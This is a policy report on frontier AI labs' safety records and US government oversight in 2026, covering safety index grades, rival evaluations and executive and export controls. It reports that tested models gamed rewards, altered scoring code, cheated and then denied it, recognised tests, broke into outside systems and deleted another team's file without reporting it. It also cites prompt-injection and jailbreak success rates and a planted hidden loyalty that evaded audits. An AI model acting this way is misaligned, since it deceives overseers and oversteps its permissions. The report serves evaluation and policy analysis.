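The record since April is mixed. Anthropic used its lead to give defenders early access, which a less careful first developer might not have done. It also showed everyone how well models could learn to hack, though Z.ai might have built GLM-5.3 without that demonstration. Staying at the frontier is easiest to justify when a company uses its lead to take precautions that its rivals would not have taken. A company that only matches its rivals' precautions could still do useful research, but it adds to the competitive pressure on other developers.

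### Proposals to slow down together

If all the leading companies slowed down at once, none would have to fall behind. On 28 July 2026 their employees published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Fortune (2026) reported had more than 1,200 signers. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. In the text quoted by SmarterX, the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a way to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. That helps explain why people from rival companies could agree on the statement, but it also means that signing required them to give up little.

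Pachocki went further in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that companies would often slow down voluntarily until there were common safety standards, and wanted governments, international bodies or outside auditors to enforce those standards. Amodei, with a similar aim, called for binding regulation in an essay that compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, including mandatory technical testing. Such rules would remove the advantage of being less careful, because competitors would have to obey them too.

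On 22 November Pachocki proposed a more specific limit. Developers would commit not to train models past an agreed level until people could monitor and understand AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, according to *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. The limit would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea.

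To calculate perplexity, a tester gives a model some text and records the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each token before seeing it. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*.

A lower score means better predictions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, while skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. If the scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to over 45%.

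Perplexity is attractive because developers can measure it during training, whereas they often discover a dangerous skill only afterwards. It may also help with a problem Pachocki had described in September. Models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

The measure has serious weaknesses. Google DeepMind researchers note that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that companies may divide text into tokens differently, so they would all need to use the same test text and a common unit, such as the score per character. A company could also stay within the limit and make its model much better at hacking through practice, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Pachocki also wants to use other measurements, but has not proposed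 a value or start date for the first limit.

The two-team example shows how much a common safety standard could achieve. At full enmity, A could win only with a safety level of 0.3 or lower, because B was willing to drop all precautions. If both had to stay at or above 0.5, A could choose 0.8, above the minimum, and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 20%. But if B secretly went down to 0.4, it would win, and the chance of disaster would be 60%. A company that follows the standard therefore needs a way to check that the others do too, including on models they have not released.

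An agreement among American companies would also have to account for developers outside it. If the leaders stopped and Moonshot continued at the same speed, its open-weight models would catch up in about three months, based on the lag in early December. It would probably take somewhat longer, because Moonshot would have no newer models to learn from. A pause longer than that would need Chinese developers to take part, or the limit would apply only to companies that had already lost their lead.

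## Comparing safety practice across developers

OpenAI and Anthropic each justify staying at the frontier partly by assuming that whoever replaced them would be less careful. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, an online commentator made a broader version of this argument. The commentator thought that Anthropic was treating a dangerous model about as responsibly as anyone could hope, but that things would have gone much worse if the first developer had been xAI, a Chinese company or a US military project. The commentator also thought that OpenAI and Google would probably have acted responsibly, though they seemed slightly less careful than Anthropic.

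A reader objected to that last judgment, finding it strange to treat quieter companies as less careful. OpenAI already checked the identity of people who wanted to use GPT-5.3-Codex for security work, and Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for software flaws, worked without publicity. The commentator admitted forgetting OpenAI's Trusted Access programme and corrected the post.

### Which parts of the argument rest on evidence

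The evidence is best for OpenAI. It started Trusted Access two months before Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so it was not copying Anthropic, and it has kept its most permissive hacking models restricted since.

The case against xAI, Elon Musk's company (now called SpaceXAI), rested on a 2025 episode in which its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The episode suggests poor testing before release, but it is weak evidence about whether xAI would have sold a strong hacking model to everyone.

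The commentator guessed that the Chinese government would have taken over a Chinese model for covert use. Outsiders can hardly check this. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the opposite of a secret takeover. But by August other companies already had models with similar hacking skills, so a government had less to gain from secrecy than it would have in April.

The worry about the military project has a precedent. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, which had kept the exploits for its own use, and criminals used some of them. The worry is therefore more than speculation, though one case cannot establish what a military project would do with a model.

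Which developer is first matters most if one of the candidates would publish the weights immediately. Otherwise, a less careful developer may catch up within months, so the safety practices of the companies just behind the leader matter nearly as much as the leader's own.

### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison of developers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts in AI and governance then graded the companies, with each expert covering only some of the areas.

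The institute sets no fixed weights within an area, so each grader decides which indicators matter most. It averages the graders' marks for each area and then averages the six areas. Information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has four, so if graders weighted the indicators within each area equally, each framework indicator would count two and a half times as much as each information-sharing indicator.

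| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- | F | F | D |
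| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gaps between the top three, Meta, and the rest are much larger.

Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own views. A company does better on information sharing if it answers the institute's survey or endorses a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But going by the letter grades, leaving out information sharing entirely would change the ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba.

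Mistral, which publishes open models, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, because nobody can stop users from retraining a model they have downloaded. But Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy or test its models for dangerous capabilities as easily as a closed developer.

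The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies on safety since 2024. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes an IEEE Spectrum article that gives the first grades, and Stocktwits reported the summer 2025 grades.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C |
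| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D+ or lower | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D | F |

The order of the top-ranked companies has barely changed. Most of the changes between the last two editions are too small to mean much, because the institute added a grader and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use. Two companies fell from D to F, and one of them, xAI, had also stopped answering the survey.

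### Promises and practice

The framework column in the table of grades mostly measures what companies have written, but a company can ignore a good policy or behave sensibly without publishing one. The risk assessment column covers tests that companies have carried out, and the current harms column covers benchmark results, incidents and how companies protect users.

A developer's grades for its safety framework and for current harms can differ a lot. Meta's framework earned a C-. Z.ai and Alibaba have not published frameworks, and each got a D- for signing general commitments and having safety teams. But both Chinese companies did better than Meta on current harms.

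A developer's framework grade can rise even as its promises weaken. Anthropic's grade rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B-, although in the meantime it had dropped its promise to pause. Graders praised the detail of its new definitions and thresholds, but one also wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". All four top companies had weakened such promises, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

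SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates only the written frameworks. It applies 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The criteria, adapted from other high-risk industries, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google rewrote their frameworks in 2026, after these ratings.

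The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for the framework grades, so the two ratings partly repeat each other. They still differ on Google, which SaferAI placed below Meta.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard last updated that September, is closer to a measure of conduct, and it publishes its weights:

| What it measures | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
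|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Helping safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risk | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
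| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Anthropic led mainly because of its risk assessments and its support for safety research. Google was ahead on planning, extreme security and preventing scheming. If only those three areas counted, with their relative weights unchanged, Google would score about 10% and Anthropic about 5%. The first developer of a dangerous model needs to be good at these three things, but no company was good at them in mid-2025.

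### xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

xAI has published a framework with some useful thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting them to decisions about release. Nor did it find a body with the authority to stop one. A grader saw "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment, which contained no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In current harms, graders criticised the company because people had used Grok to create sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. This is better evidence about xAI's caution than the MechaHitler episode, because it concerns a foreseeable misuse that the company failed to block. It supports the commentator's suspicion without proving it.

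Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing more detail about how its models could cause harm and how it looks for risks. It also pays outsiders to find catastrophic flaws. Graders thought its framework was weak on chemical and biological weapons and noted that its board has no power over releases. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable as written, but the company has enforced an agreement that forbids a former employee from criticising it. A jury also found it liable for $375 million in a case over children's safety.

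None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework. Z.ai was the only one to answer the survey, and graders credited it with some ability to respond to incidents and to limit threats from internal use. They criticised its plan for extreme risks, which is to follow government guidance, as "complete passivity". Alibaba did better on benchmarks than graders had expected and was open about its models' tendency to misbehave. Graders also thought it responded properly when one of its agents acted without permission. They had little to assess at DeepSeek.

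Chinese companies also work under laws that Western ones do not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents give them a stronger baseline on some indicators. A company that obeys such rules may see less need for a voluntary policy, so the lack of a framework is weaker evidence of carelessness in China than in the United States. Without one, however, outsiders still cannot tell what the company would do with a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview.

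The institute chose the companies for the index in April, partly from a public leaderboard, and left out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model in early December. Evidence on Moonshot's safety practice therefore comes mostly from tests of its models.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind. Both published results on 27 August.

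Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the joint exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They put the models in simulated situations with some external safeguards switched off. They looked for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, and tested whether a model could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before answering, did at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. This result is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to report it.

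OpenAI's half of the exercise covered jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming, and whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user contradicts them. The type of model made more difference in this exercise than the company that built it. VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

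Each company chose its own tests and had probably used similar ones to improve its own models, which would favour those models. The exercise also covered only models that were already public. It showed that rivals can examine each other's models without much trouble, but the 2025 results do not apply to the models either company sells now.

### Outside tests in 2026

Many of the 2026 tests concern *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from several developers on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check, guessing the answer from nearby data or altering the program that scores the work. This behaviour matters for controlling a dangerous model because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on their exercises.

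UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In METR's tests in February and March, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one set of tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). No developer had solved the problem by the summer, regardless of its grade.

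The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company Gray Swan launched on 1 December with reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

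| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia also had rates of 10% or more, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

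The gap between those two companies may be smaller than it looks. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. One scenario could account for nearly the whole difference between Astra and Fable, but it could not explain the rates of Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google's results vary so much that the developer's name is a poor guide to any one model. OpenAI's results have also changed quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* described GPT-5.6 Sol as particularly prone to cheating in July, and by November its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, was near the bottom of Gray Swan's list. A judgment about which company was safer, based on the July results, might have been wrong by winter.

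The order also depends on the danger being tested. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, which were among the best results. They succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons, Gray Swan found a 2.9% chance of success per attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon.

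Gray Swan also runs public contests. In November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. The rate was 0.3% for the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the easiest, Nemotron. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 messages for an even chance of breaking Terra and six for Nemotron. A patient attacker could break either, but a developer that monitors its users would have far more time to notice an attack on Terra. Nemotron is also an open-weight model, so users can modify it to weaken its safeguards, and a test of the released version shows them at their strongest.

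Gray Swan has some ties to the companies it tests. It has tested safeguards for Anthropic and introduced twelve of its benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's own model performed so badly that there is little sign of favouritism toward the company. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Test results depend on whether the tester uses a model through the company's app or its API, whether outer filters are on, and how large the token budget is. UK AISI and METR's cheating tests used different tasks from Gray Swan's, so Anthropic's fall from 80% with Opus 4.6 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5 does not measure its progress. In one earlier comparison of cheating, simple changes to the instructions altered models' behaviour enough that the researchers called such tests noisy and easy to game.

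Models also recognise tests. Anthropic found in March that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. According to a December report listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. OpenAI's newest models also have the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's list. They may be more honest than their rivals or better at noticing when someone is checking, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which.

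Public comparisons also miss unreleased models, which matter most for first-developer control. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after its staff had used models broadly for some period. It looks worse than its rivals on this point partly because they did not disclose their own practice.

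### How much evaluators can see

Evaluators who work inside the company before a release could fill some of these gaps if they have enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access, labeled AL1 to AL3. These labels are unrelated to Epoch AI's scale for automated research.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them |
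|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the written reasoning | Basic facts, such as which safeguards exist |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see the probabilities of possible words and some internal signals, and train the model on their own data | Also its testing methods and how well its filters work |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change all the model's internal signals | Also full internal test reports and details of its training data |

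More access mainly reduces the risk of missing something. When a model fails at a dangerous task, an evaluator at AL1 may not know whether it was unable or unwilling to do it. At AL2, the evaluator can train the model to try and see whether it then succeeds. AL1 is also unreliable for finding hidden behaviour. Researchers planted a secret loyalty in a Qwen model, and their conversation-only audits failed to detect it. At AL3, an evaluator can look for internal signals associated with lying.

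Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 for a model that far exceeds its predecessors or whose release depends on the results. Mythos Preview meets both conditions for AL3.

Evaluators usually get black-box access and little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

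Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with deep access could leak details that help attackers or rivals, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle this with temporary accounts, supervised visits and confidentiality agreements, and that a company can offer much of AL2 and AL3 through an API without handing over the weights. Banks already let auditors see commercially sensitive records on such terms, so secrecy is a weak reason for refusing all access beyond AL1. Delaying a release for longer tests is a more serious concern when a rival is a month behind.

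Some evaluators now get more information than AL1 provides. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on whether its models might sabotage its work, together with an independent review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes this as practice for future requirements. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If those auditors all ask the same questions with the same access, they could produce the first comparison that includes unreleased models.

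### Whether better ratings go with fewer incidents

The four companies whose models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 are the four with the highest grades. OpenAI, ranked second, had the most serious case, and Anthropic, ranked first, disclosed the most separate cases. No similar break-ins by models from xAI, Mistral or the Chinese companies are known. Taken at face value, the record suggests that better-rated developers have more incidents.

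The number of incidents a company reports is almost certainly not a reliable measure of its safety, because companies differ in how much they test and how hard they look for incidents. Suppose one in 1,000 test runs goes badly wrong at every company. A company that does 10,000 runs and notices 90% of its incidents would report about nine. One that does 1,000 runs and notices 10% would most likely report none. Anthropic found its cases only by searching its old records, and it isn't publicly known whether xAI or DeepSeek has searched theirs. The leading companies also had the models most capable of breaking into systems.

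The ratings match the companies' openness after the incidents somewhat better. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents unprompted, while Google, which has the same information-sharing grade as OpenAI, did so only after a newspaper asked. But an index that rewards disclosure should predict disclosure, so even a close match would be little evidence of safety.

Developers compare differently when judged by harm from products already in use. xAI has both a failing grade and a very bad record with sexual images, but some agreement between the two is expected because incidents are one of the indicators behind the current-harms grade. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides, but at the same level of care, companies with more users will face more such lawsuits.

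Anthropic's technology has also been tied to serious harm, despite the company's grade. Graders criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision. If so, the red lines allow more than many readers of the company's policy would expect. A developer that cannot find out how a customer used its model also has limited control over it.

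There are too few cases to settle the question. Even if the severity of the break-ins had matched the order of the four companies' grades perfectly, chance alone would produce such a match one time in 24. Irregular's error also caused the cases at three of the companies, so there were only two independent failures. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before any of the break-ins became public, so its next edition will be the first to count them. Companies that searched their records and published what they found could then lose marks relative to companies that never searched.

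## How governments came to decide who gets access

A bad grade does not stop a company from releasing a model, and in April 2026 the US government had no set procedure for doing so either. The White House began by asking Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to fear that the wrong people would gain access to the model's hacking skills. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government, so they were partly protecting their own access. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Anthropic had wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120.

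The request was a sharp change of policy for President Trump. On the first day of his second term, he had revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to test new models for safety and share the results before release. From late April, Anthropic worked with officials on a new approach. Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing the same day, so the White House had presumably dropped its objection by then.

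### The executive order of 2 June

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot create new legal duties for companies unless an existing law allows it. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers.

The framework covers models based on their hacking skill. Agencies measure this with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides whether a model is above a classified threshold. A model above it becomes a *covered frontier model*. Skill at helping people make biological weapons does not count.

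A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other *trusted partners*, the organisations approved for early use. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, which went to partners on 7 April, the government could have had the model from 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's own staff got an early version. Because the 30 days count back from the release to partners, a partner stage of 63 days, as in Project Glasswing, would put the government about three months ahead of the public. The timetable does not require a participating company to hand over a model it keeps for internal use, because there is no planned release to count back from.

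In May, Trump had walked away from a draft order that gave the government 90 days to review models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and an early version would have made the review mandatory. First developers' leads had lasted only a few months, so a 90-day review could have taken up most of a lead before any outside defender saw the model.

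There are sensible reasons to classify the tests. Developers could train a model to do badly on a public test, and other governments would learn from a published threshold what the NSA considers dangerous. But outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats two similar models alike.

Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they found and distribute fixes. People were finding flaws far faster than maintainers could fix them, and the clearinghouse was meant to address this.

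A clause in the order bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that Trump would have needed a statute to create a licensing system this way lawfully, either an existing one, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The clause limits only that section and leaves the government's other legal powers alone, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

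### The export-control directive

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a written order to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

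Export controls require a company to get permission before it sends sensitive goods or technology to another country. They can also apply inside the United States. Under the *deemed export* doctrine, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner in California is treated as exporting it to that person's country. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the department cited concerns about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Congress had used the same phrase in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which required the government to identify and control such technologies.

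Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported no known earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model. The legal basis was open to question because Fable's users receive only answers, never the weights, and the Commerce Department's older guidance on cloud computing had treated running software on someone else's servers as a service rather than an export of the software. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, which left that question unresolved.

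Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because the directive took effect at once and the company could not check users' nationality in real time. Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig notes that many requests come from other companies' software, which may call the model automatically on behalf of staff in several countries.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
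|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | The government approves a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and later traced that knowledge to the report by Amazon researchers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later gave a vaguer explanation. He wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

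A ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for a weakness in Fable's filters, since an American criminal could exploit it too. It made even less sense for Mythos 5, because Glasswing partners used that model without the cyber filters and had nothing to bypass. The ban is easier to understand if officials were also uneasy about foreigners having models of this class at all. It may also reflect the legal power the department had available, since export law is about foreigners.

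Anthropic objected that officials had described the bypass only orally, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, as defenders do every day. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a law with clear and fair procedures.

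The technical part of this objection held up fairly well in later tests by Anthropic and CAISI. The company's emphasis on the fact that nobody had found a universal bypass was less convincing, because UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. A government that waited for a complete universal bypass might act too late. Officials may have had further evidence, but the public cannot assess it because it has not been published.

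Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and trained a classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while talks about Fable continued. Fortune (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

The same day, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

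- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic staff to help with the testing
- quick warnings about serious bypasses and misuse, and participation in the new clearinghouse
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research
- work towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals and did not call them conditions for lifting the controls. But its best model had been off the market for more than two weeks, which gave it a strong reason to be generous. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute, drew the wider lesson in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* that the government can suspend an American developer's main product with little warning, using criteria the public has never seen.

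### GPT-5.6 and the lists of partners

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with what it called a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The company had discussed the change with the White House offices for science policy and cybersecurity, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

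Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. PYMNTS reports that the White House had approved them, and the risk consultancy RANE (2026) writes that the government vetted them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but that it saw cooperating as the best way to get wider access.

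The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. The 13-day delay was short compared with the 63 days between Glasswing and Fable 5. The White House obtained it with only a request, made two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to a company's product. No official had announced a bypass or designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model, and the framework did not exist yet.

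The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system had become voluntary in name only. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but some of his allies disliked the change too. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, warned that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios's *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The phrase "de facto licensing" fits what happened to GPT-5.6 well, except that a company refused a real licence usually gets written reasons and can appeal.

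In July the White House's influence extended to the access programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, so the claim needs some caution. Anthropic's October rules partly support it, because they give the government a role in reviewing applications for the highest tier, though not for the lower two.

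### A framework that only some companies have read

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, companies came to Washington to go through it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among them, and reports that the White House had no plans to publish the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

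Because the framework is secret, developers that haven't read it don't know whether their models will need a review, while those that have can plan their launches around one. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from smaller laboratories. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Their position is especially awkward because the government can ask OpenAI to pause a closed model after release, but it would have to settle any doubts about an open-weight model beforehand.

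The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view, but anyone outside the chosen companies would have had the same questions.

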